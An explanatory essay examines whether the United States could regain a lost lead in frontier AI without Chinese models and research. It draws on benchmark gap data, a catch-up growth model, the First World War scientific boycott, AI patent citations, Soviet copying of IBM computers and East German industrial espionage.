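# Could the United States regain a lost lead in frontier AI without access to foreign models and research?

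## What it would mean to lose the AI lead, and what "necessary" means here

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A country holds the frontier AI lead when its developers have the best of these models, and the size of the lead is the number of months a rival needs to match them. In December 2026 the United States holds the lead and China is second, some months behind. If the two countries changed places, American developers might have to catch up without Chinese models, papers, engineers or licences, since either government could cut off access to them. Whether they could do so is hypothetical, because Chinese developers have not held the lead so far.

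A June 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs* argued that American firms were ahead in AI but far from secure, and that Washington should prepare for the possibility of losing the competition, according to Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025). Four months earlier, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had briefly matched the best American model (The Next Web, 2026). In the worst outcome the essay described, a rival's economic and military power grows with its AI, while American industry cannot keep up because it cannot build on Chinese models. The essay held that the United States could survive being second if it adapted.

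Most of the essay's advice is for users of AI. It recommends that companies be able to switch models cheaply and to check a strong foreign model's answers against those of a weaker, trusted one. It also says a hospital should use a Chinese diagnostic model if it is far more accurate than the American ones. The hospital can benefit without learning how to make such a model, but a developer that wants to catch up has to learn how. The essay gives little support for its claims about how developers could do this. It does not show that building on Chinese models would return them to the frontier, or that it is the only way to get there.

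### Who leads now, and by how much

Most people who measure the gap in percent report that it has nearly vanished. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relayed an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence in July, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave an even lower figure in October.

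Analysts who measure the lead in months see a larger gap. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, which only American models have topped since 2023. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it well behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about that Beijing company's model. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reported that on 8 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all ten top places in the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

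| When | What the source compares | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Arena scores, from users' votes | 39 points, or 2.7% | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests | about 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence estimate | 6% | ChinaTechNews |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a similar set of tests | about 6 months | CAISI |
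| October 2026 | Performance of the top models | around 3% | China Daily |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 18 points (65 against 47) | Huxiu |

### Why points and months disagree

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where only the differences between scores matter. A lead of 39 points predicts that the stronger model wins about 56% of comparisons. For May 2023, Fortune (2026) reported scores of more than 1,300 for the best American model and fewer than 1,000 for the best Chinese one, which predicts at least 85%. The gap in users' preferences therefore did shrink, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would turn 2.7% into 1.6% without changing any of the predictions.

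Easy tests also hide differences between models. On three school mathematics competitions, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, which leaves almost no room for a gap. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The measured gap depends heavily on which tests are used. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, its model was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI is part of a rival government, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

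CAISI uses a method from school testing to convert scores into a gap in months. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single ability score. Tasks that every model solves have very little effect on that score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and 460 points below GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, a 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

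Measuring a lag in months is also imprecise, because the frontier moves in jumps. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scores 151.6. That is above GPT-5 of August 2025, at 150, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025, at about 153.5. The lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. The margin of error on Kimi's score, 148 to 159, includes both models' scores. Epoch AI also puts the average lag of freely downloadable models since January 2026 at four months or eight points, but it estimates the frontier's recent pace at 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months.

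The time lag that a gap in points represents depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. Seven points are six months of progress at today's pace, but would be a year at half that pace. A follower can therefore stay the same number of points behind while its lag in months shrinks.

Part of the 18-point gap comes from a change in how the Artificial Analysis index is calculated. The gap was 4 points in January, but the company has since revised the index. According to Huxiu, unpublished questions now carry 60% of the weight and complex tasks for AI agents 55%, and Chinese models are weak on the kinds of research and software work that these changes favour. The rest of the increase looks real. In little more than a month the gap grew from 12 points to 18, as the best American score rose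 by seven and the best Chinese score by one. Artificial Analysis (2026) was already using the revised index by late October, so the revision does not explain those six points.

First impressions of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, were misleading. When the company announced it in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed American lead of six to twelve months might have disappeared. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 tests published by Moonshot, on which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the best American models did so in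 20 on average. That assessment was preliminary and covered only cyberattack skills. But *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, also pointed out that K3's unofficial score on the Epoch index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which means that this strong model arrived about on schedule.

Together, this evidence suggests that the American lead is about half a year, give or take a few months, and that it grew during the autumn. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lead. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had called the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). The two judgements are compatible, because AI is now progressing fast enough that a lead of a few months can mean a large difference in capability.

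The lead also belongs to a country, so it doesn't change hands when one American company overtakes another. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped it in December, but the lead stayed in the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers. The United States would lose the lead if just one of those dozens passed all three. American developers could then have trouble hiring the leader's engineers, which is seldom a problem among themselves, because engineers move far more easily between San Francisco companies than between San Francisco and Beijing.

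### How knowledge gets from a leader to a follower

Technology exchange is any passage of knowledge between countries, whether or not anyone pays for it. Its forms differ in what they carry:

- Papers and technical reports carry methods and results, as far as the writers choose to put them down.
- Products and model files carry the finished thing, which a follower can use, test and take apart.
- Model outputs carry samples of what a model can do, one answer at a time.
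- Licences and joint production carry the right to make something, often together with drawings, training and visits from the engineers who made it first.
- People who change jobs or countries carry what they have learnt.
- Theft can carry any document or file without the owner's consent, though it seldom brings along anyone who knows how to use it.

Model files are unusually important in AI. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without going through Z.ai. The model file does not contain the training data or the many failed experiments behind the model.

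Distillation needs even less access. A follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can do this through an ordinary paid service, so a leader that keeps its model files secret can still leak part of the model's ability to its customers. The follower learns only what the answers to its questions reveal.

Some knowledge can be acquired only through people. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey, such as an engineer's sense that a training run has started to go wrong before any single measurement is enough to prove it. The boundary between tacit and documented knowledge depends on what the leader writes down. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a special instruction from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. If Z.ai had kept the instruction private, outsiders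 would have measured lower scores even with the complete model file.

Absorptive capacity is the skills, equipment and research effort that a follower needs before it can use foreign knowledge. Even to test GLM-5.2, CAISI needed several kinds of advanced Nvidia chips and staff who could set them up. An organisation without these would have gained little from having the model file. American developers have plenty of such chips and staff today, which makes them a different kind of follower from a country that is building its first AI industry.

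### Strictly necessary, necessary in practice, or helpful

The claim that "the United States would need access to Chinese technology" can mean three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. To distinguish them, let N be the time American developers would need to catch up without access, A the time they would need with access, and D the deadline after which catching up would no longer matter much.

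Access is *strictly necessary* if N is infinite, meaning that no amount of time and money would be enough without it. It is *necessary in practice* if N is finite but longer than D, while A is within D. It is merely *helpful* if the follower would meet the deadline either way, but access saves time or money. If both N and A are longer than D, access would speed up the work, but the follower would still miss the deadline.

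In all of these, "access" refers to what the leader learns after the follower is cut off. American developers would keep everything they already had, including every Chinese paper they had read and every model they had downloaded. Strict necessity is therefore a very strong claim. It implies that American researchers could never make some later Chinese discovery themselves, even knowing that it was possible.

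The *Foreign Affairs* warning requires access to be necessary in practice, but nothing stronger. If access were only helpful, American developers would catch up later and at greater expense, which would be unpleasant but well short of the worst outcome in the essay. Much then depends on the deadline, D, which nobody knows for AI. A leader whose AI systems speed up its own research might be out of reach within a year or two. If the leading developers keep overtaking one another as they do now, the deadline could be much later.

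One historical example of a country catching up without access would refute the claim that no country can, but it would not settle whether access was necessary in practice, which also depends on how soon the country had to catch up. Suppose that Northland develops a far better battery and shares no papers, samples, licences or engineers. Southland works alone and matches the battery after eleven years. With a licence, it would have taken four. If the world's car makers all chose their battery suppliers within the first six years and then stayed with them, Southland's battery came five years too late, and access was necessary in practice. If the main customers were instead electricity grids, which go on buying for thirty years, eleven years was soon enough, and a licence would only have been helpful.

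The historical record would show the same eleven years in both versions. Southland never had the licence, so a historian would have to estimate the four-year figure from countries that did. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If Southland had bought the licence and caught up in four years, that would not prove it needed the licence to catch up.

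## How much foreign knowledge speeds catching up: a model and the measurements

Estimating how long a follower needs to catch up, with and without access to foreign knowledge, requires a theory of how followers make progress. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1965) proposed one that economists still use. In it, a country's technology improves faster the further it lags behind the best in the world, because there is more left to copy, and education speeds up the copying. *The role of human capital in economic development* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 1994) extended the theory to countries that also invent things themselves. Education did little to explain why some countries grew faster than others when the paper treated it as an ordinary input to production, like machinery, but it helped when the paper assumed that education affects how fast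 productivity rises.

### The catch-up model

Let T be the level of the leader's technology, growing at a rate L, and let A be the level of the follower's. The follower's technology grows at the rate

g + c(T − A)/A

where g is what the follower achieves through its own inventions and c is the speed at which it borrows. The fraction (T − A)/A is the gap between the two countries, measured against the follower's own level. A follower with half the leader's technology has a gap of 1, so borrowing adds c to its growth rate. At 90% of the leader's level the gap is one ninth, and borrowing adds only a ninth as much.

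It is easier to follow the ratio a = A/T, which reaches 1 when the follower draws level. This ratio grows at the follower's growth rate minus the leader's, which gives

da/dt = a(g − L) + c(1 − a)

The first term compares how inventive the two countries are, and the second is how much borrowing speeds up the follower. As a approaches 1, the second term shrinks to zero however large c is, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. Its progress relative to the leader then depends only on the difference between g and L.

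Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's technology grows at a rate L = 1.0 a year, which multiplies it by 2.7 every year, and the follower starts at a = 0.5, half the leader's level. The leader was at that level about eight months earlier, so the follower starts eight months behind.

| Own invention (g) | Borrowing (c) | What happens to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | Draws level after about 3.5 years |
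| 1.2 | 0.5 | Draws level after about 1.9 years |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Settles at 83% of the leader's level, about two months behind |
| 0.9 | 0 | Falls another 1.2 months behind every year |

When g is 1.2 and there is no borrowing, the ratio a grows at 0.2 per year and takes ln 2/0.2, or about 3.5 years, to double. With borrowing, the equation becomes da/dt = 0.5 − 0.3a. Its solution, a = 1.67 − 1.17e^(−0.3t), reaches 1 after about 1.9 years. When g is only 0.9, the equation is da/dt = 0.5 − 0.6a, and the ratio levels off at a = 0.83. There, borrowing exactly offsets the follower's shortfall in inventiveness of 0.1 per year, so the two countries grow at the same rate and the gap never closes.

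Borrowing therefore shortens the wait, but a follower can overtake the leader only if it invents faster than the leader does. In the example with g = 1.2, access would be necessary in practice if the deadline were two or three years away, but only helpful if it were five. With g = 0.9, the follower never draws level, even with access. After three years, it is about three months behind with access and about twelve months behind without it. If being within three months of the leader counted as catching up, access would be strictly necessary for this follower, according to the model.

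Access to the leader's knowledge saves much more time when g is only slightly above L. If g were 1.05, or 5% above the leader's rate, the follower would need about 14 years to catch up alone and less than four with borrowing. If g were 2.0, twice the leader's rate, it would need eight months alone and seven with borrowing. For American AI developers, g would depend on their engineers and, above all, on their computing power.

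The model is simplified in several ways. The single number c covers every form of technology exchange, although the forms work differently. Setting c to zero means that the follower learns nothing from the leader, not even which problems have a solution, and few real embargoes are that strict. In the model, the leader also borrows nothing from the follower, which is wrong for AI, because Chinese and American developers read each other's papers. If a two-way cut-off also slowed the leader by lowering L from 1.0 to 0.9, the follower with g = 1.2 would catch up on its own in 2.3 years instead of 3.5.

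Copying is not free either. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) point out in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* that if it were, countries and firms would have little reason to pay for their own inventions. They discuss an earlier model by Barro and Sala-i-Martin in which copying becomes more expensive as the follower approaches the leader, and show that it leads to the same kind of long-run result.

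The model also covers researchers who must choose between copying and inventing. Copying yields more than inventing only when the gap is wide. With the numbers above (g = 1.2 and c = 0.5), researchers should switch to inventing once their country passes 29% of the leader's level. By that rule, a country eight months behind should already have its researchers inventing, and should copy mainly what takes them little time.

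### When a follower cannot absorb the leader's technology

The original model overstates how much countries that are far behind gain from borrowing. At a tenth of the leader's level, the gap is 9, so with c = 0.5, borrowing would add 4.5 a year to the follower's growth, more than four times the leader's growth rate. In practice, a country with few engineers cannot use most of what it sees. Benhabib and Spiegel's 2002 paper, a draft of a handbook chapter that appeared in 2005, therefore tests a second version, the logistic model, in which borrowing adds only c(1 − a). This comes to 0.45 a year at a tenth of the leader's level and can never exceed c.

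In the logistic model, a follower keeps losing ground if c + g is less than L, because even the greatest possible help from borrowing does not make up for its weakness in invention. With g = 0.4 and c = 0.5, for example, a follower would settle at 45% of the leader's level in the original model, but in the logistic model its relative level sinks towards zero. This result depends on whether the follower has the skills to borrow and invent fast enough (its absorptive capacity), and not on the size of the initial gap. The starting point can matter in other models. *Catching up and falling behind* (Stokey, 2014) models developing economies, and in it a country either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates, depending on its policies and where it begins.

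Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 and found more support for the logistic one. They estimated that in 1960 a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling for it to keep up with productivity growth in the United States, the leader in their sample. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. They note that this is not a formal test of the model, since the threshold comes from the same data. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

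The United States is far from such a trap, at least as measured by schooling. The choice of model also matters little for a capable follower that is close behind. With g = 1.2 and c = 0.5, catching up takes 2.1 years in the logistic model instead of 1.9. The trap could become relevant if the leader's AI came to depend on equipment or skills that American developers lacked, because c might then be very small even if the leader published everything.

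### Scientists cut off by the First World War

We can't work out the real size of c from the model alone. The best evidence comes from Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018). *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* examines what happened when the First World War cut scientists off from research in enemy countries. Scientists who cite the newest and best papers write more influential papers themselves, but this may only be because the most productive scientists tend to cite one another, as the three economists explained on VoxEU. The war, by contrast, cut off access for reasons unrelated to how good any particular scientist was.

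In 1914 the scientific world split into an Allied camp, which the United States later joined, and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists continued to boycott their former enemies, though the boycott weakened over time and ended in 1926. Harvard's librarians stamped every journal issue with its arrival date, so the delays can be measured. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took 100. The British journal *Nature* was never more than about a month late. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

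Scientists soon lost track of the other side's work. Citations of recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Citations of the enemy's pre-war research showed no such drop, which suggests that most scientists were unaware of the newer papers rather than too hostile to cite them.

To find out whether this hurt their own work, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had depended on foreign research with scientists who had not. American biochemists, for example, worked in a field that Germany led, and 32% of the top research they cited before the war came from the opposing camp. The share was only 6% for American biologists, whose field was strong at home and in Britain. If access matters, the biochemists should have lost more than the biologists after 1914, even though both worked in the same country through the same war. The full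 comparison covers 8,734 university scientists from many countries between 1905 and 1930, and adjusts for each scientist's usual output and career stage, and for bad years that affected everyone.

A field as dependent on research from the enemy camp as American biochemistry published an estimated one-third fewer papers a year than it would have with American biology's low dependence. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent, the estimated loss was 55% compared with a field that relied only on top research from home.

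Important discoveries declined even more than ordinary papers. Before the war, a scientist in a dependent field had about a one in a thousand chance each year of publishing work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. The estimated drop was about as large, so the chance nearly disappeared. This estimate rests on only 234 nominees, so it is less certain than the one for papers. The dependent scientists also introduced fewer new technical terms, and fewer terms that later appeared in American patents. One term introduced in this period, "magnetron", appeared in patents more than 9,500 times. It names a device later used in radar sets and microwave ovens.

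The war could have harmed these scientists in other ways, for instance if they lost students to the draft or were diverted to weapons research. But the results hardly changed when Iaria and colleagues left out the chemists, who did most of the weapons work, or when they adjusted for each country's war deaths. Scientists in dependent fields also did not die in unusual numbers.

The same pattern appears within the United States, where there was no fighting. American scientists in the dependent fields had been gaining on their colleagues until 1914, then fell back sharply, and were still behind through the 1920s. With only 11 fields to compare, that break in the trend falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries lost about half as much as those who had relied on the enemy, but both that smaller loss and the difference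 between the two groups could be due to chance.

### Why the very best papers mattered most

Iaria and colleagues repeated the analysis with top research defined as the 1%, 3% or 5% of papers in each field that scientists later cited most. For the same degree of dependence, losing access to the top 1% hurt about twice as much as losing the top 3%, and more than four times as much as losing the top 5%. Because the top 3% includes the top 1%, the papers between those two cutoffs must have mattered even less than the top 3% as a whole. Apparently a small number of papers open up new lines of work, and losing most of the rest does little damage.

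Strong scientists also seem to have made more use of these papers. Scientists with above-median output before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the others, by measures such as papers and new terms. But the weaker scientists lost more as a proportion of their prewar output, because that output was so small.

For AI, this suggests that the total number of Chinese papers an American developer can read is a poor measure of access. If China led, it could publish thousands of routine papers, withhold the ten most important results, and still cause most of the harm of a complete ban. How soon the best results arrive also matters. A delay of 500 days is more than twice the current American lead in AI, so a follower that got every Chinese result that late would be learning how to build models that the leader had replaced long before.

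The two camps' research topics also diverged. Iaria and colleagues used a program that measures how similar two papers' titles are in meaning, and found that similarity across the enemy line fell sharply after 1914, compared with similarity within each country. This is not necessarily bad for science, since a follower working alone might find a route that the leader had missed. But the fall in output shows that, on balance, isolation harmed the scientists who depended on the other side.

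The loss is close to that in the worked example, where the follower with g = 1.2 and c = 0.5 initially grows at 1.7 a year with borrowing and 1.2 without, a fall of 29%. The match is only suggestive, because the number of papers is not the level of a technology and the wartime journals did eventually arrive. The study does not measure how long American biochemists would have needed to catch up with the Germans, with or without German journals. It does show that a capable follower can lose a large part of its output when it loses access, but still make progress. Two thirds of the papers still appeared, although breakthroughs nearly stopped.

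### Foreign and domestic research across countries

Economists have also tried to measure how much countries gain from each other's research. Coe and Helpman (1995) found that research spending abroad raises productivity at home, and Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that trade may carry some of the know-how. Eaton and Kortum (1999), who studied the five leading research economies of the time, estimated that research done abroad was about two thirds as potent as research done at home. Keller (2004) surveyed the field and concluded that foreign sources account for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries.

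The United States was an exception. According to Benhabib and Spiegel's summary, Nadiri and Kim (1996) found that domestic research was important for American productivity, while foreign research contributed more in countries such as Italy and Canada. Much of this difference comes from how much research each country does. Suppose that the United States did half of the world's research and Canada did 3%, and that both were equally good at borrowing, with foreign research two thirds as potent as domestic research. For every 100 units of research in the world, the United States would benefit from 50 of its own and the equivalent of 33 from abroad, so 60% of its benefit would come from home. Canada would benefit from 3 of its own and the equivalent of 65 from abroad, so only about 4% would come from home.

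If the United States lost the lead in AI, it would still be a large country and could still do a large share of the world's AI research, even while China had the best model. To that extent, it would continue to depend little on foreign research.

Size is only part of the explanation, because the United States was also ahead for most of the period these estimates cover. In the catch-up model, a leader gains nothing from borrowing, however good it is at it, because there is nothing better to borrow. Low dependence in those years is therefore weak evidence about the American value of c. If the United States fell to half the leader's level, with g = 1.2 and c = 0.5, borrowing would supply 29% of its growth, even with no change in its ability to borrow.

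These estimates also count research by volume and average it over whole economies. The wartime study found that a few top papers matter far more than the rest, so a country could do half of the world's AI research and still miss most of the important work. American science as a whole was strong in 1914, but American biochemists depended heavily on Germany. Their experience is a closer precedent than the national averages for a United States that is behind in one field.

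### Who cites whom in AI patents

Some evidence concerns AI itself, although it comes from years when the United States was ahead. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise AI patents and applied it to millions of patents granted up to 2023. In tests, about 97% of the patents it labelled as AI were correctly labelled, compared with 41% for the US patent office's own method. By this count, China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197. AI made up about a fifth of all patents in each country.

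A patent usually cites earlier patents it builds on, so citations give a rough picture of where inventors get their knowledge. Simple counts would be misleading because the number of Chinese patents has grown so quickly that there are many more of them to cite. Fang and colleagues therefore divide the number of citations to each country's patents by the number of earlier patents that country had granted. They then divide the foreign rate by the domestic rate.

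Suppose there were 3 million American and 1 million Chinese patents to cite, and a group of Chinese patents cited American ones 600 times and Chinese ones 400 times. That would be 200 citations per million American patents and 400 per million Chinese patents, a ratio of 0.5. Although most of the citations went to American patents, the inventors would be relying on American work only half as much as on Chinese work, relative to the number of patents available. A ratio of 1 would mean that they had no preference.

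On this measure, the two countries' reliance on each other has risen since about 2005, in AI and in other fields. An earlier study of all technologies, by Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), found that links between the two countries strengthened in the early 2000s and weakened more recently. Fang and colleagues find no such weakening in AI, at least up to 2023.

The reliance is uneven, however. Chinese AI patents rely on American patents more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents rely on Chinese patents less than other American patents do. The imbalance is greatest in areas that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. The catch-up model predicts roughly this pattern when the United States leads, because the follower borrows most where it has the most to learn and the leader finds little that it needs.

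The low American figure is weak evidence that the United States can do without Chinese knowledge because, like the cross-country estimates, it describes a country that was in front. China's experience as the follower may be a better guide to what American developers would do if they were behind, and Chinese AI inventors drew heavily on American work. Americans might borrow less easily, since far more Chinese engineers read English than American engineers read Chinese, although this would matter less for papers that Chinese developers publish in English.

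Patents are also an incomplete record of how knowledge moves in frontier AI. Developers publish many methods in papers and model files and keep others secret, and patent citations need not include any of them. The data end more than a year before DeepSeek released R1, so they don't cover the period when American developers have had the most reason to study Chinese work.

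## Why papers and copied products are often not enough

A follower that has read the leader's patents or bought its best product may still be unable to make that product. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) explains why by distinguishing products from technology, which it defines as the know-how required to design, build, maintain and use a product. A country that imports a computer gains technology only if its engineers can work out from the machine how to make another.

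### What copying reveals and what it leaves out

Suppose a follower buys one of the leader's best chips. Engineers can use it to learn that such a chip is possible and how fast it runs. They can recover the circuit by opening the chip and tracing the connections. If they also steal the design documents, they learn the intended dimensions and tolerances instead of guessing them, and can then draw the chip perfectly.

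Engineers who want to manufacture a product from a paper or a copy also need the settings for every production stage, test results that separate good batches from bad ones, suppliers of pure enough materials, and staff who can run the equipment. It would help them to know which approaches the leader tried and abandoned, because otherwise they will repeat some of those failures.

Soviet engineers had trouble copying the Texas Instruments 7400 series, a family of American chips. According to *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), a declassified CIA report, their first circuit diagrams were identical to the originals, but production problems forced them to change the design. They added a transistor to keep another one from saturating, a state in which it is slow to switch off. American manufacturers had come to solve the same problem by adding gold to exactly the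 parts of the chip that needed it, which Soviet plants perhaps could not yet do. The circuit diagrams did not show how to place the gold.

An owner can also leave out details on purpose. The German company BASF patented the Haber-Bosch process, which uses a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction, to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Its patents detailed the apparatus, temperatures and pressures, but not the catalysts or how to prepare them. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process, according to *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012).

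A licence gives a follower permission to use a technology, but it fills the gaps left by papers and copied products only if the licensor's engineers are also there to answer questions. In a joint factory, the follower's staff can watch the work and make their mistakes under supervision. The follower can also get this knowledge without the owner's cooperation by hiring an expert, though one person rarely knows the whole process.

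### The Soviet copy of IBM's computers

The Soviet Union began as a capable computer builder. In 1951 it completed the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, only two years after the first British one. The United States then pulled far ahead. In 1964 and 1965 IBM introduced System/360, a family of computers in which any program written for a small model would also run on the larger ones, so customers could upgrade without rewriting their software. IBM had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970.

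The Soviet Union's own attempt at such a family, the Ural-10 series, appeared at almost the same time. It was hard to program and poorly suited to office work, and Goodman doubts that Soviet plants made more than 1,000. Goodman also thinks the Ural-10's real American counterpart was an IBM series of 1960 and 1961, which would put Soviet designers four or five years behind in 1965.

The Soviet government then decided to copy IBM's System/360. V. K. Levin, the engineer who led the pilot project, describes the decision in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. In January 1967 a government commission recommended reproducing a foreign design exactly, so that existing foreign programs would run on it. Until the end of 1969, the government considered licences from the British company ICL and from Siemens in West Germany. These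 licences were cheaper than IBM's, but the government did not provide the foreign currency in time, and it settled on IBM's design without a licence. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a senior Soviet academician had leaked a plan to follow System/360 about five years before the official decision.

Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project, called Ryad (Russian for "series"). By 1973 it involved 70 to 80 enterprises and several hundred thousand people. The first prototypes appeared in 1971, six or seven years after the American originals.

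Soviet engineers copied design ideas faster than they copied chip manufacturing or finished computers. They adopted one way of connecting a computer's components only a couple of years after Western manufacturers had used it in similar machines. But the CIA judged that the Soviet Union was five to seven years behind in chip manufacturing and about seven years behind in finished general-purpose computers.

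IBM gave away much of its software, but Soviet engineers still had trouble copying it. The microcode, the lowest layer of software, breaks each instruction into electrical steps and depended on the speed of IBM's own components. It was practically useless on Soviet chips, so engineers had to write their own. The operating system, which manages the whole machine, transferred better, but Western experts judged that duplicating it took about as long as IBM had needed to write it. The copiers met many small mismatches between the two kinds of hardware, had little experience testing large programs, and found it difficult to motivate young programmers to do such tedious work.

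Soviet designers also copied ideas that the West was giving up. Western publications had praised circuit boards with many layers, and the Soviets used twelve-layer boards in one large computer model, the ES-1050. American designers typically used no more than four layers in similar boards, because every extra layer lowered the share of boards that worked. The CIA suspected that Soviet designers didn't realize Western designers had changed their minds. Some of the finished computers barely worked for long periods after installation.

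East German engineers did much better with the same IBM design. Their ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system without problems and was somewhat faster than the nearest IBM model, though it was also a later machine. Its circuit board did not appear to be a copy of any Western one. The benefit of copying a foreign design evidently depends a great deal on the copier's own engineers.

### Did copying keep the Soviet bloc behind?

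Critics of the decision can argue that a country that only copies stays behind by at least the time each copy takes, because it cannot begin before the original exists. If copying takes seven years, its newest machine always matches a seven-year-old original. Later models must also follow IBM's choices to stay compatible with IBM's programs. The CIA expected the lag to grow, and predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. That lag of roughly fifteen years would have been far worse than the position in 1965.

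Levin argues that the choice was reasonable. Nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write original system software of the kind customers needed, while IBM's already existed. Translated IBM manuals were on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops. Companies in Britain, Germany and the United States had adopted similar designs, which suggested that the basic idea was sound, and the European alternatives later fell further behind IBM. Levin led the project and has an interest in defending it, but the CIA also thought that the bloc had avoided many risks and in some cases saved labour and time. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) called the family backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic and technological importance.

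The defence gives the better account of what computer users needed in 1969. The Ural series had failed, and Ryad gave Soviet offices disk storage and printers that could handle Cyrillic text. Copying also seems unlikely to have caused most of the growing lag. Another CIA report, *Soviet Computer Technology*, attributes the lag to weaknesses in basic electronic tools and an entrenched bureaucracy, and an original Soviet design would have suffered from both. But the critics are right that the bloc could not pass IBM by copying it. In the catch-up model, the bloc borrowed some technology but invented too little of its own, so it settled behind the leader.

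American AI developers who fell behind would be far better equipped than Soviet computer makers were. But they too might be tempted to reproduce the leader's latest model, which would leave them less time to develop the next one.

### What East Germany gained from spying

Soviet engineers learned more from IBM's public and confidential documents than from taking apart its machines. The best measurement of how much a whole economy can gain from stolen information comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) studied the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989.

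The two economists matched the intelligence service's information to industrial sectors and compared it with the productivity gap between West and East Germany in each sector. They measured total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap narrowed more in sectors that received more stolen information, as expected if the information helped. They estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War.

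If East Germany had been at half the Western level, for example, it would have been at about 43% without spies. An economy growing at 2% a year needs about seven years to gain that much, so this was a large gain from two decades of spying. Even so, East Germany remained far behind. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* summarises an earlier version of the study, which estimated that the average gap would have been 9.5% bigger without spying.

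A small number of high-quality items produced most of the gain. Iaria and colleagues found the same for the best scientific papers in the First World War, so two different channels seem to depend on a few important pieces of knowledge. The gain was also larger in sectors where East Germany was already close to the Western frontier. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, because engineers who can almost make a product can do more with the missing knowledge.

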